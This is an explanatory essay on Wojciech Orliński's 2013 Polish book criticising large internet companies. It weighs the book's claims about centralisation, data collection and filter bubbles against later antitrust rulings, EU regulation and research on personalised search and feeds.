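# Wojciech Orliński's "Internet. Czas się bać" (2013) and its case against the large internet companies

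## The book, its author and its reception in Poland

*Internet. Czas się bać* ("Internet: Time to Be Afraid") is a 286-page polemic by the Polish journalist Wojciech Orliński, published in Warsaw in 2013 by the media company Agora. Orliński argues that a handful of large internet companies have deprived their users of privacy, free speech and paid work, among other things. Most of them run platforms, meaning online services such as Google Search, Facebook or Amazon through which other people's content, goods or messages reach users.

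Orliński, born in Warsaw in 1969, is a chemist by education and has taught chemistry since 2020. He wrote for the daily *Gazeta Wyborcza* from 1997 to 2021 and headed the Solidarity trade union at Agora, the newspaper's publisher, from 2011 to 2021. He also writes science fiction, and the magazine Przekrój's author note, *Wojciech Orliński*, credits him with the first biography of the novelist Stanisław Lem. Aspen Institute Central Europe's profile, *Wojciech Orliński*, lists the 2013 book as an essay on the dangers connected with the internet's development. In 2019 he published a life of Paul Baran, the Polish-born engineer who did pioneering work on the global network in the 1960s.

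Agora published both the newspaper that employed Orliński and the book in which he attacked the newspaper's rivals. Newspapers and platforms compete for the same readers and advertising money, and Orliński, as a union leader, represented people whose jobs depended on the outcome. His arguments may still be sound, but he and his publisher both have a stake in the dispute when he writes about journalists losing work.

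### Hopes for a network of equals

Orliński was writing against expectations that had developed along with the internet. The Kraków sociologist Marta Juza describes them in detail in *Internet w życiu społecznym* ("The Internet in Social Life", 2016), which compares what people once hoped for with what they got.

University researchers built the early networks, and Juza, following the sociologist Manuel Castells, sees in them the academic values of free inquiry, open access to findings and cooperation in the search for truth. The designers wanted scholars to communicate freely and gave little thought to controlling the flow of data. Programmers who called themselves hackers did much of the later development. They brought academic openness to software and turned it into an ethic of working out of passion, sharing one's achievements and resisting limits on freedom. Some members of the youth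 counterculture of the 1960s and 1970s also set up their own small networks to talk without restrictions from the authorities and pursue their dream of an egalitarian society.

The internet became commercial in the mid-1990s, after the US National Science Foundation, which managed the network, decided to privatise it. Companies then made it easy enough for ordinary people to use. According to Juza, those already online welcomed this because they expected the wider public to benefit as they had. Politicians and business people were just as keen, but for other reasons. American politicians wanted their country's internet firms to grow faster, and the firms wanted profit. Academics hoped to spread knowledge, and the heirs of the counterculture hoped to emancipate individuals. Juza points out that these aims often contradicted one another, though few people noticed at the time.

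The optimists assumed that everyone on the network was equal. If any user could reach any other directly, nobody would need an intermediary. Amateurs could then replace much of what the professional media make, no editor could block a piece of information, and scattered individuals could find each other and form a movement. Juza concludes that the assumption was false. She quotes Orliński mocking one part of it, the belief that merely getting an IP address (the number that identifies a device on the network) would "in some magical way" make everybody creative.

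Juza compares Orliński's joke with the 90-9-1 rule, a rule of thumb that 1% of users create content, 9% edit it or pass it on, and 90% only read or watch. The surveys she cites found more participation than that. A few per cent of users regularly did creative work such as writing a blog, and roughly 25% to 35% posted occasionally on forums or social networks. Orliński's point still holds, since most people posted nothing.

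### ACTA and the case for free copying

Hopes for online mobilisation had been met more often, including in Poland. In January 2012 the Polish government was about to sign the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement (ACTA), an international treaty on counterfeit goods and breaches of copyright and other intellectual property. Gera (2012) reported for the Associated Press, in *Polish websites to go dark to protest ACTA*, that several popular sites planned to go dark for an hour on 24 January. The link-sharing site Wykop warned that "ACTA will limit the rights of each of us". The groups behind the protests feared online censorship, but the authors' society ZAiKS backed the treaty as a protection for creators.

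Poland and 21 other EU states signed ACTA on 26 January, according to *Opinia publiczna o ACTA* (2012), a report by the Polish polling institute CBOS. Street protests had already begun. Krytyka Polityczna, a left-wing publisher and magazine, counted ten thousand protesters in Kraków and four thousand in Poznań, and estimated that up to 100,000 people protested across the country in three days. The sociologists Jurczyszyn, Kuczyński and Rakusa-Suszczewski (2014) write in *Obywatele ACTA* ("The Citizens of ACTA") that the scale surprised even the organisers and that the media seemed lost for the first days. The protests changed the government's position and set off a wave of similar movements across Europe, according to Gracz's *On the role of copyright protection in the information society* (2013).

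A year before Orliński's book, a great many Poles protested in the streets to defend the internet against governments and copyright enforcement. Michał Woźniak, a free-software activist, took part in the campaign and wrote his own account of it, *Subjectively on Anti-ACTA in Poland*. He also summarized the outlook behind the campaign in a talk he gave in Katowice in June 2013 and again in Warsaw that October.

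In *Internet is not a problem*, Woźniak (2013) starts from a difference between objects and files. Someone who gives away an object no longer has it, but the basic operation with files is copying, and even "moving" a file to another drive means copying it and then deleting the original. People therefore lose nothing by sharing files, and Woźniak credits this with making Wikipedia, free software and the volunteer-made map OpenStreetMap possible. He argues that businesses that relied on copying being difficult will fail, as the makers of horse-drawn buggies did when cars came. He considers it tragic to spend money on laws and technical locks that make copying hard again, when the same effort could go into an economy that treats the user "as a partner, not as a thief".

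On his blog, Woźniak applied the idea to schoolbooks, where it looks strongest. A Polish family paid around €150 a year for one child's set. The government planned to spend €11 million on 18 textbooks that anyone could then copy and adapt. Authors would still be paid under this scheme, but once, in advance. Publishers complained that the programme would destroy a market worth about €250 million. Woźniak replied that a threat to someone's business model is no argument against the product that threatens it, and he suggested that publishers could make money from good printing or from editions adapted to particular schools.

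Newspaper reporting is harder to fund through government commissions than textbooks are, because a ministry knows which textbooks it will need, but nobody can order next month's news in advance. A press that depended on those commissions would also have a conflict of interest when reporting on the government. Woźniak's talk contains no plan for paying reporters. It also leaves out Orliński's subject, the companies that own the services where so much of the sharing takes place. Woźniak does not mention Orliński, and nothing indicates that he had the book in mind.

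The quarrel had turned bitter by this time. Woźniak writes that the film-maker Maciej Strzembosz, then chair of the Polish chamber of audiovisual producers, called file-sharers thieves and free-culture activists "Google's pawns", and that two of the activists sued him for libel. Anyone who criticised Google in Poland in 2013 risked sounding like an ally of the copyright industry.

It is not known whether Orliński was such an ally over ACTA. Juza quotes him and discusses the protests in the same article but doesn't connect the two, and no statement by him on the treaty has been found. His employer and his dislike of Google might suggest that he favoured stronger copyright, but he could have wanted Google to pay authors and still opposed the treaty.

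### The plan of the book

The fullest account of the book is a review by the media scholar Magdalena Szpunar, in *Prawdowatość Internetu i pęknięta bańka informacyjna* ("The Truthiness of the Internet and the Burst Information Bubble") (Szpunar, 2015), which lists the chapters. Eight of the nine have titles that begin "How we lost...", and they cover, in order, freedom of choice, rights, access to information, privacy, freedom of speech, work, culture and transparency. Szpunar compares the effect to Hitchcock, with the tension rising from one loss to the next. The ninth chapter is about how to get it all back, but she doesn't report Orliński's answers.

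The word "lost" fits some chapters better than others, because people can only lose what they have had. Journalists did have jobs before the platforms came, and people who read a paper at breakfast left no record of which articles they had lingered over. The word fits the chapter on transparency less easily if what was lost is the open network of scholars and hackers. Juza, again following Castells, dates the internet of ordinary people and business to 1995, when the network's privatisation was completed, and few of Orliński's readers can have used it before then.

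### Reception

Szpunar liked the book, though she found faults in it. She complains that most new publications about the internet repeat stereotypes and truisms, and she thinks Orliński's stands out from them. Although he had said it was not a scholarly work, she praises him for documenting his facts in footnotes with a scholar's care. She thinks this gives his argument a solid base that personal experience of the internet could not. She also agrees with him that people rarely debate the internet critically because they are afraid of looking like enemies of progress.

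Despite the book's alarming title, she places Orliński among the balanced sceptics and says that he is no technophobe. She thinks his picture of companies earning money from content they did not create is at times something of a caricature, and that he mentions many of the dangers without developing them. She also questions his defence of Apple, his neglect of states as a threat and his view that the traditional press escapes censorship. She ends by counting the book's disputable claims in its favour because, in her view, nothing in scholarship is more worrying than complete agreement.

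This praise calls for some caution. Szpunar was a sympathetic reader, having published her own book in 2012 on how the internet reproduces the patterns of mass communication. She cites that book in the review when discussing the centralisation of online services and the 90-9-1 rule. She commends Orliński's footnotes but does not report checking any of them. Long stretches of the review describe other people's ideas, chiefly those of the comedian Stephen Colbert and the activist Eli Pariser, so it is sometimes hard to tell what Orliński himself wrote about them.

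Beyond this, the record is thin. No press reviews, interviews about the book or sales figures have turned up, so its readership is unknown, as is any response from the companies it attacks. Polish academics made some use of it. Juza quotes it as a journalist's ironic comment, alongside research on what internet users do, and a Polish article on the parts of the web that search engines do not reach lists it in its bibliography. These citations show that some media scholars knew the book, but not that it changed the public debate.

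### Blaming people and not the network

Six years later, Orliński's own newspaper, *Gazeta Wyborcza*, printed a defence of the internet by the computer scientist Wojciech Cellary. The network's fiftieth anniversary had prompted articles and broadcasts blaming it for the evils of the modern world. Cellary (2019) objects to this coverage in *50 lat internetu* ("50 Years of the Internet") and does not name Orliński.

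Cellary writes that the internet consists of smartphones, cables, routers, servers and satellites that work together very reliably, and that it is people who lie, steal and hate. The network changed how writing reaches the public. Editors used to select what was worth publishing, and in the worst case censors also decided what could appear. Now anybody can address the whole world unchecked, which has widened freedom of speech but also let falsehood and hatred spread on a mass scale. He thinks people were horrified because the internet showed them how much evil they have in them.

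Cellary still thinks something should be done, and he compares the internet to cars. In 2018 road accidents in Poland killed 2,838 people and injured 37,000, and he blames drivers. No sensible person wants to ban cars because of this, but over the years societies have added airbags, crumple zones, speed limits, traffic lights, fines and penalty points. He wants similar measures for the internet and asks readers to help work out what they should be.

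Cellary's comparison brings him closer to Orliński's position than he may have intended. Drivers answer for speeding, but manufacturers build the crumple zones and fit the airbags, so a society that copies the history of road safety will regulate the companies as well as the users. Cellary does not draw this conclusion, and his column mentions no companies. He describes the internet much as the early enthusiasts had, as a flat structure in which everyone connects with everyone, and Orliński's case depends on that description being out of date.

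## How a network without a centre came to be run by a few companies

The flat structure that Cellary described did exist, as an engineer's design for carrying messages. Paul Baran worked it out in the early 1960s at the RAND Corporation, a think tank that served the US armed forces. He wanted a means of communication that could survive a nuclear war, as the Internet Hall of Fame's *What Do the H-Bomb and Internet Have In Common?* (2012) recounts. Telephone calls at the time ran through large exchanges, so a few bombs could have cut off a whole region. Baran proposed linking every node to several neighbours, with no central exchange. The network would cut a message into small blocks, and each node would pass a block on by any route that still worked. Engineers call this packet switching, and Lemelson-MIT's *Paul Baran* lists it among the fundamental concepts behind modern computer networks.

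Orliński compared the internet of 2013 with this picture. In a passage that Szpunar quotes, he writes that it was supposed to be a network of equal nodes and that "nobody foresaw this centralisation." Services then gathered users in a few places. He argues that people use Facebook because everyone is there, even though better tools exist. As a result, a handful of firms came to dominate the internet, and he names Google, Amazon, eBay, Apple and Facebook. In Szpunar's summary, he believes these firms want control over people's lives and often pursue it by dubious, unethical or illegal methods.

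Szpunar gives only the titles of the chapters on choice, rights and transparency, but the argument bears on all three. Someone who would lose too much by leaving a service has to accept whatever terms its owner sets, and the owner has little reason to explain them.

She also thinks that centralised services contradict the technical foundations of the internet, which is only partly right. When a billion people open Facebook, their data still travels by many routes, much as Baran planned, and then arrives at one company's computers. His design kept messages moving when parts of the network failed, but it did not limit how many people could choose the same destination. Some owners of nodes could therefore become much more powerful than others, even if all the nodes were equal in how they carried messages.

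### Why people stay where everyone else is

Orliński describes a pull that economists call a network effect. A service becomes more useful to each user as more people join it, which makes it hard to leave. If a hundred friends all use one social network, and each friend a person can reach there is worth one point, everyone gets 99 points. If a rival has a better design that makes each friend on it worth two points, everyone would get 198 points if all hundred moved.

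But if Anna moved alone, she would go from 99 points to none. If 33 friends had already moved to the rival, she would get 66 points on either service, so she would gain by switching only after a 34th had moved. The first 33 people to leave are worse off unless others follow. Each person therefore has a good reason to wait, and all hundred friends may stay for years on a service they like less.

The example assumes that people use one service at a time. If Anna can keep her old account and open a second one, trying the rival takes little more than some extra time. Many people joined Instagram or TikTok without closing their Facebook accounts. A service with many users may also still lose them. MySpace was the leading social network in the United States until Facebook overtook it in about 2009.

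Facebook had far more users than MySpace ever did. The 2018 Polish article *Wielka czwórka dobroczyńców naszego świata czy czterech Jeźdźców Apokalipsy* ("The Big Four Benefactors of Our World or the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse") put Facebook's daily users at 1.2 billion, each spending about 50 minutes on the service.

Network effects can also be limited to one country. Juza cites a survey of the sites Poles used most in March 2015, in which the auction service is Allegro, a Polish company. Buyers go where the sellers are, and in Poland the sellers were on Allegro. eBay is therefore an odd choice for a Polish book about companies that nobody can avoid. Amazon and eBay also competed for many of the same shoppers, so "monopolistic", Szpunar's word for all five firms, is too strong for at least one of them.

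### Did the winners earn their place?

Concentration on the web is older than Facebook. In the late 1990s the physicist Albert-László Barabási and his colleagues studied the links between web pages. According to a 2003 article by Barabási and Eric Bonabeau, cited by Juza, a great many sites had a dozen or so links or fewer, while a relatively small group had thousands or even millions. If people had linked at random, most pages would have had roughly similar numbers. Barabási and Bonabeau explained the unequal distribution by the way the web grows. People who make a new page tend to link to pages they have heard of, and they are more likely to have heard of a page with many links, so the popular pages pull further ahead.

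These findings make it hard to accept that nobody foresaw centralisation, since researchers had measured a form of it a decade before Orliński wrote. They do support his larger point that an open network can become very unequal without anyone planning it. But links measure popularity, and a popular site does not necessarily have power over anyone. A few sites still dominated the web in 2015, though Juza adds that some of them were different from those of a dozen years earlier.

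By her own account, the successful firms won because they understood what customers wanted and gave them attractive tools. Google offered a convenient search engine that worked well, and Facebook suited a society in which people manage their own networks of acquaintances. The firms gained an advantage over their competitors and then eliminated them. The firms' international reach also helped.

Juza also points out that users needed intermediaries. Few people have the money or technical skill to reach a large audience by themselves, so what they post "on the internet" goes into a space lent by a company. Without a good search engine, they would struggle to find anything. American law also helped the companies by freeing them from liability for material that infringed copyright if they removed it on request. Poland passed similar rules in 2002.

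Her account and Orliński's are compatible if they describe different stages. A firm can win its first users by being better and keep them later by other means. In the US government's case over Google's search engine, Judge Amit Mehta accepted in August 2024 that Google had built the best search engine in the industry, but ruled that it had kept its monopoly illegally. Google had paid companies such as Apple more than $26 billion in 2021 alone to make its search engine the default.

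The payments explain a good deal of Google's position, and they suggest that Google didn't trust quality alone to keep its users. Orliński's remark about Facebook doesn't explain that position, because people don't need their friends to be on Google to use it.

### The defence of Apple

Apple was the largest recipient of those payments. Szpunar objects that Orliński defends Apple while criticising Google and Amazon, but she does not give his reasons, and no other account of them has been found. His defence is more puzzling because he lists Apple among the dominant firms himself.

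There was already evidence against treating Apple as an exception. Juza recalls that near the end of 2010 Amazon, Apple and PayPal, which eBay then owned, all withdrew their support from WikiLeaks, the site that published secret government documents. Three of the five firms had therefore used their position against the same publisher.

In July 2013, the year Orliński's book came out, Judge Denise Cote ruled in New York that Apple had conspired with five large publishers to raise the price of e-books. Amazon had been selling many new bestsellers for $9.99. Under their agreements with Apple, the publishers set prices themselves and gave Apple 30% of each sale, and many of those books went up to $12.99 or $14.99. An appeals court upheld the ruling in 2015 by two votes to one. The dissenting judge thought Apple had helped competition by entering a market in which Amazon had about 90% of sales.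 Someone who feared Amazon most could have defended Apple on that ground, but it is not known whether Orliński did.

The later cases concern the App Store, through which Apple controls what people install on an iPhone. The games company Epic sued Apple and lost most of its case. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers decided in 2021 that Epic had not proved Apple to be a monopolist, but she ordered Apple to let app makers tell customers about other ways to pay. Apple then charged a commission of up to 27% on purchases made through links to those other payment methods, and in April 2025 she held the company in contempt for defying her order. The European Commission, the EU's executive, fined Apple €1.8 billion in March 2024 for stopping music services from telling iPhone users about cheaper subscriptions elsewhere.

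These rulings contradict Orliński on freedom of choice. Apple may still have deserved better marks than Google on privacy, since it earned most of its money from selling devices and needed less personal data for advertising. Polish writers on the subject have since stopped making an exception for Apple. In *Ile kosztuje wolność w sieci?* ("How Much Does Freedom Online Cost?"), Osiński and Osińska (2022) count it among the "Big Tech" firms that dominate the internet, together with Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Meta (formerly Facebook) and either Microsoft or Netflix, but no longer eBay.

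### What governments have done about it

American authorities sued all four of the remaining companies between 2020 and 2024. The results up to the end of 2025 were mixed.

| Company | The US government's case | Position at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Monopoly in search | Lost in 2024; kept its Chrome browser |
| Google | Monopoly in advertising technology | Lost on two of three markets in April 2025 |
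| Meta | Purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp | Won in November 2025 |
| Amazon | Treatment of sellers and prices | Trial set for February 2027 |
| Apple | Monopoly in smartphones | Judge refused to dismiss the case in June 2025 |

After Google lost in court, the Justice Department wanted it to sell Chrome. In September 2025 Judge Mehta refused to order the sale, partly because AI chatbots had begun to compete with search engines. He banned exclusive contracts and ordered Google to share some of its search data with rivals, but let it keep paying for a prominent place on other companies' devices.

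Meta's victory matters most for Orliński's argument because the case was about social networks. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law alongside the Justice Department, wanted to undo Meta's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. It argued that Meta had a monopoly in services that connect friends and family. Judge James Boasberg rejected this because people had come to use Facebook and Instagram much as they used TikTok and YouTube, to watch videos by strangers. Americans spent only 17% of their Facebook time and 7% of their Instagram time looking at friends' posts.

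If so, "everyone is there" had become a weaker reason for using Facebook than it was in 2013. People who mainly watch strangers can switch to another service without persuading their friends to move too. But Boasberg's decision concerned Meta's position at the time of the trial, so Orliński could have been right about Facebook in 2013. Meta also kept Instagram and WhatsApp, so it remained one of the most powerful companies on the internet whether or not it met the legal test for a monopoly.

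The methods alleged in the cases against Amazon and Apple resemble those in the example of the hundred friends. The Federal Trade Commission accuses Amazon of punishing sellers who offer lower prices on other sites, which would make it harder for a cheaper rival to attract shoppers. The Justice Department accuses Apple of making messages between iPhones and other phones work badly, so that people who leave the iPhone become a nuisance to their friends. Both companies deny breaking the law.

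The European Union's Digital Markets Act (DMA) instead places special duties on the largest platforms to keep markets open, and regulators do not have to prove a monopoly first. A company normally qualifies if it runs a service with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and has either €7.5 billion in yearly EU turnover or a market value of €75 billion. In September 2023 the Commission named Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The first four are among Orliński's five firms and had kept their power ten years after the book. The Commission did not name the fifth, eBay, which had become an ordinary large company.

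In April 2025 the Commission imposed its first DMA fines, €500 million on Apple for restricting what app makers could tell customers about cheaper offers, and €200 million on Meta for making users either accept the combining of their personal data or pay for a subscription. The law allows fines of up to 10% of a company's worldwide revenue. Apple's revenue was about $390 billion a year, so its fine came to roughly half a day's worth. That sum alone was unlikely to change Apple's behaviour, and the Commission's power to order changes and impose further penalties is a more serious threat.

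### Getting it back

Szpunar leaves the remedies in Orliński's last chapter out of her review, so readers cannot tell from it which of them governments have tried. They can still ask whether the measures governments did take fit his diagnosis.

One part of the DMA fits it very closely. If another messaging service asks, Meta has to let that service's users exchange messages with people on WhatsApp and Messenger. In the earlier example, Anna could then move to the rival by herself, still reach all 99 friends, and get up to 198 points at once. The network effect would still exist, but the connected services would share it, so it would no longer belong to one company.

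Meta announced the first two partners, the little-known BirdyChat and Haiket, in November 2025. Users have to switch the feature on, and they can't reach friends who haven't. The rule doesn't cover Facebook's social network, the service Orliński complained about, so anyone who leaves it still loses contact there with everyone who stays.

Orliński returned to the origins of the network in 2019 with a biography of Baran, which Agora also published. The online shop zakupywgodzine.pl describes Baran as a visionary who foresaw video conferencing and online shopping and knew that the internet would threaten privacy and democracy. The shop also says that he persuaded American generals to invest in his idea and created the internet.

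Baran's own account was more modest. The summary of *An Interview with Paul Baran* (O'Neill, 1990) mentions the objections he met and his 1966 decision not to build the network. The Arpanet, the internet's forerunner, grew out of an official's wish to reach several different computers from any one terminal. Baran told Wired that it was not developed to withstand nuclear strikes.

Orliński's choice of Baran, who worried about privacy and democracy, as a hero suggests that he still took those dangers seriously six years later. It doesn't show that Orliński had changed his mind about centralisation. Baran could have foreseen that computers would expose people's private lives without foreseeing that so much of this would happen on systems owned by a few firms.

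## Data collection, personalised results and hidden censorship

Orliński's warnings about privacy, access to information and free speech form a connected argument. A company offers a free service and earns money from advertising. To target the advertisements better, it collects data about its users and builds a profile of each one. It also uses the profile to choose what each person sees, and the person cannot tell what has been left out. The evidence for the advertising and data collection is much stronger than the evidence for this hidden filtering.

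### Paying with attention and data

According to Szpunar's summary, Orliński argues that the free internet is a myth because either advertising pays for a service or its users pay in some hidden way. Batorski (2011) had already written that users of Google's and Facebook's free services "pay with attention" when they look at advertisements.

Commercial television also sells its viewers' attention, but a broadcaster learns little about any one viewer. Wysokińska (2015) explains in *Zanik prywatności jako narastający problem społeczeństwa informacyjnego* ("Loss of Privacy as a Growing Problem of the Information Society") that online companies learn a great deal about each user. Advertisements work better the more closely they fit the person, so Google recorded its users' locations, searches and correspondence. Its email service, Gmail, had 425 million users in June 2012. Google's software also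 scanned messages sent to Gmail users by people without Gmail accounts, who had never agreed to exchange their data for the service. Google stopped using the contents of Gmail to choose advertisements in 2017.

Searches alone can identify a person. In 2006 the internet company AOL published three months of searches by about 650,000 users, replacing their names with numbers. Dziekan-Łanucha (2018), in *Strategia zaciemniania jako odpowiedź na cyfrową inwigilację* ("The Strategy of Obfuscation as a Response to Digital Surveillance"), recalls that *New York Times* reporters identified one of them, a widow in her sixties, from her searches. Even without a name, a search company can use such records to infer someone's interests, health, wealth and education, and sell advertisers access to people of that kind.

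Google also uses the profile to fit search results to the person. Dziekan-Łanucha points out that this is self-reinforcing, because people who like their results search more often and so reveal more. Facebook has a similar cycle, in which users see what their friends have posted and post something themselves so as not to fall behind.

Wysokińska accepts that many people willingly trade privacy for convenience. She also blames users for carelessness, such as posting photographs of their new bank cards. But few people read the terms they agree to, and they may not know what a company keeps. When the Austrian law student Max Schrems asked Facebook for his data, he received a CD that included private messages he had deleted.

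In November 2023, Meta began charging Europeans €9.99 a month to use Facebook and Instagram on the web without advertisements, the offer for which it was fined under the DMA. Orliński was right that users had been giving up their data in exchange for these services all along, though the subscription price doesn't show what that data was worth.

### Clicks and truth

Orliński writes that Google sees information as a commodity to extract and process with industrial efficiency, whether it is true or only "truthy" (p. 80). He argues that Google, like any industrial producer, puts quantity ahead of quality and wants to deliver as many links as possible and have people click them as often as possible.

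Truthiness (*prawdowatość* in Polish) is Stephen Colbert's word, from 2005, for what feels true to someone who hasn't checked it. Colbert also joked about "wikiality", a reality that matches the current version of Wikipedia. Szpunar takes the joke seriously and thinks a majority, or sometimes a minority, decides what is true on Wikipedia. She underrates Wikipedia. Experts who compared 42 science entries for the journal *Nature* in 2005 found about four errors per entry in Wikipedia and three in *Encyclopaedia Britannica*.

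Orliński's remark about clicks gained some support in 2023, at the trial over Google's search monopoly. Pandu Nayak, the company's vice president for search, testified about a ranking system called Navboost, which draws on about 13 months of users' clicks. Google therefore rewards pages for attracting clicks, although it also uses many other signals.

Clicks can be decent evidence of a page's quality when readers can check what it says. People soon learn which train timetable site is accurate, because a wrong timetable makes them miss the train. They have no such check on a rumour about a plane crash, so a page that merely feels true may get as many clicks as a true one.

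### The Smolensk example

Orliński's strongest claim about free speech, on the same page, is that only the internet has fulfilled the censors' eternal dream of "a censorship so perfect that the audience is unaware of its existence".

Orliński's argument draws on the filter bubble, Eli Pariser's term for the information a service selects for each person using data about them. Google announced in December 2009 that it would personalise search for everyone, and Pariser published his book on filter bubbles in 2011. In Szpunar's summary, each person is alone in their bubble, usually doesn't know it exists and never chose to enter it. People who buy a left-wing or right-wing newspaper, by contrast, know that they have chosen one.

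Orliński gives a Polish example of personalised results on page 223. On 10 April 2010 a Polish government plane crashed near Smolensk in Russia, killing President Lech Kaczyński and 95 other people. Official investigators found that the crew had descended too low in fog, but many supporters of Law and Justice, the party led by the president's twin brother, suspected an explosion. Orliński writes that Google shows a Law and Justice supporter evidence of TNT on the plane, and shows a supporter of Civic Platform, the governing party at the time, evidence for the official version.

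"Censorship" is a strong word for personalised results, because censors try to keep a text from everybody. Either camp could find the other's evidence by typing different words, but Orliński warns that people won't look for something they don't know is missing.

The TNT story also had a source other than personalised search. On 30 October 2012 the national daily *Rzeczpospolita* reported on its front page that investigators had found traces of explosives on the wreck. Prosecutors denied it the same day. After Law and Justice returned to power in 2015, a government subcommittee promoted the explosion theory for years. The two camps could therefore have formed without Google. The passage that Szpunar quotes mentions no comparison of their search results.

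### What search engines change

Pariser counted 57 signals that Google used to personalise results, among them location, type of browser and earlier searches. He wrote that Google collected them even from people who had not signed in. Szpunar repeats the figure and suggests that escaping the bubble may be impossible. Yet she contradicts this in a footnote, where she says that deleting cookies, the small files by which websites recognise a returning browser, is enough for Google to treat someone as a new person. The number of signals doesn't show how much they change the results.

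In *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (2013), Hannak and colleagues measured how much Google personalised its results. They had 200 people run the same searches through their own Google accounts and compared the results with those from fresh accounts. On average, personalisation changed 11.7% of the results. They then created artificial users who differed in one respect at a time, and found that only location and being signed in to an account made a measurable difference. If Polish searches worked similarly, the two camps in the Smolensk dispute would have seen mostly the same links when they typed the same words.

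How people use their results matters more. Robertson and colleagues (2023), in *Users choose to engage with more partisan news than they are exposed to on Google Search*, recorded the browsing of about a thousand Americans around the 2018 and 2020 elections. Partisan and unreliable sources made up a larger share of the news participants chose than of the news Google showed them.

The results people see also depend on the search terms they choose. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies with nearly 10,000 participants. People tended to choose terms that fit what they already believed, for instance asking about the risks of caffeine instead of its effects, and then received answers to match. When the researchers broadened a search tool's results, participants changed their minds more.

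Orliński's two camps could form even if Google kept no profiles of its users, because someone who types "Smolensk TNT" will get different pages from someone who types "Smolensk pilot error". Google would still share some responsibility, since it could broaden the results.

### What social feeds change

Social feeds give companies more influence because users see posts they never searched for. In 2015 three Facebook researchers, Bakshy, Messing and Adamic, published *Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook*, based on 10.1 million American users who had stated their politics. Bohuszewicz (2019), in *System operacyjny naszego życia* ("The Operating System of Our Lives"), calls the paper a neat way of shifting the blame from Facebook's algorithm to its users, who like being among similar people.

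The numbers support Facebook less than that suggests. Its ranking reduced the chance of seeing a political news story from the other side by 8% for liberals and 5% for conservatives, and users' own choices about what to click reduced it by a further 6% and 17% respectively. Ranking therefore had slightly more effect than choice among liberals and much less among conservatives. For liberals, friends mattered more than either. Only about 24% of the political news their friends shared came from the other side, compared with about 45% of the news shared by random users.

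Such figures don't measure whether what people saw changed their opinions. Nyhan and colleagues (2023) tested this with Meta's cooperation in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*. For three months around the 2020 US election, they showed some of their 23,377 participants about a third fewer posts from like-minded sources. This did not measurably change the participants' political attitudes.

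Liu and colleagues (2025) built an imitation of YouTube and steered almost 9,000 people towards balanced or increasingly one-sided videos. Their title gives the result: *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. An experiment lasting a few sessions can't rule out an effect that builds up over years.

Two experiments on X, formerly Twitter, did find effects. Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to reorder the feeds of 1,256 people for ten days, as reported in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. When they moved posts hostile to the other party or to democracy further down, participants' feelings towards that party warmed by about two points on a 100-point scale. Moving such posts up had the opposite effect. The reordering changed the tone of the feeds more than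 their political variety, so the study provides evidence about anger and only indirect evidence about filter bubbles.

Gauthier and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, assigned nearly 5,000 American users to either a chronological feed or X's algorithmic feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched to the algorithmic feed moved towards conservative positions on some questions, including the war in Ukraine. Those who switched to the chronological feed did not move back. The algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, and users kept following these accounts after they switched.

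This last result makes it hard to separate personalisation from choice, because users chose to follow the accounts but the algorithm had shown them those accounts first. The effect also differs from the Smolensk example, in which each camp becomes more convinced of its own view. X's algorithm pushed people in one direction and showed them fewer posts from traditional news organisations, and they had no easy way to notice. Orliński's warning about invisible selection describes X better than his Smolensk example describes Google.

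### Surveillance by states

Szpunar objects that Orliński treats internet companies as almost the only threat to people's freedom and money. She writes that he forgot the many states that want to control their citizens, and names the US National Security Agency (NSA) as the perfect example.

She was writing in 2015, with hindsight. Penguin's *Orwell versus the Terrorists* (2015) dates the *Guardian*'s first publication of documents leaked by the NSA contractor Edward Snowden to 5 June 2013. Five days later, Zawadzki's *The Phantom of Total Surveillance Hangs over America* (2013) reported in *Gazeta Wyborcza*, Orliński's newspaper, that the NSA was receiving records of every call made by customers of the phone company Verizon. It is unclear whether Orliński's book came out before or after Snowden's disclosures, but he was still writing after the TNT report of October 2012, so he may have finished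 only a few months before them.

He could still have discussed state surveillance. The security expert Schneier (2013) had warned of it in March in *The Internet Is a Surveillance State*, giving examples of people whose online traces identified them despite their precautions. For Poland, Wysokińska cites the Panoptykon Foundation, a Warsaw group that campaigns against surveillance, which counted more than 1.85 million requests by public bodies for telecommunications data in 2011. The objection therefore holds, although the NSA is an unfair example if the book came out before June.

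Snowden's documents also showed that the two threats are closely connected. Through its PRISM programme, the NSA obtained data that Google, Facebook, Apple and other companies already held. The companies' profiles made the agency's work easier, because a state can demand only data that somebody has stored.

### The press as a comparison

Szpunar also disputes Orliński's view that the traditional press, unlike the monopolised internet, is free of censorship. She gives no examples, but there are some from Poland. In 2021 the state-controlled oil company Orlen completed its purchase of Polska Press, which published 20 regional dailies, and many of their editors soon lost their jobs. It is less clear whether the *Rzeczpospolita* case was censorship. The paper's publisher dismissed the reporter and the editor-in-chief within days, which could have been interference or a reasonable response to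 a badly supported front-page story.

Omissions are still easier to spot in a newspaper than in a personalised feed, because everyone who buys the paper gets the same pages and a rival can point out what its editors left out. Outsiders can't easily do this when the feed differs for every user.

### Privacy law since 2013

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. It requires companies to have a legal ground for using personal data, gives people the right to see the data a company holds about them and often to have it deleted, and allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover. The law gave users much more control than they had in 2013, but Google and Meta still earn most of their revenue from targeted advertising.

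In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to loosen the GDPR. Information would count as personal data for an organisation only if that organisation could realistically identify the person, and companies could more easily use personal data to train AI. In February 2026 the EU's data protection authorities urged lawmakers to reject the new definition. The AOL case is a reason to be cautious about it, because the company had assumed that identifying users only by number would hide who they were.

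Schrems used Snowden's disclosures to challenge the transfer of Europeans' data to the United States. The EU's Court of Justice struck down two transfer agreements, in 2015 and 2020, because they gave too little protection against American surveillance. The EU's General Court upheld a third agreement, from 2023, in September 2025, and the French politician who had challenged it appealed.

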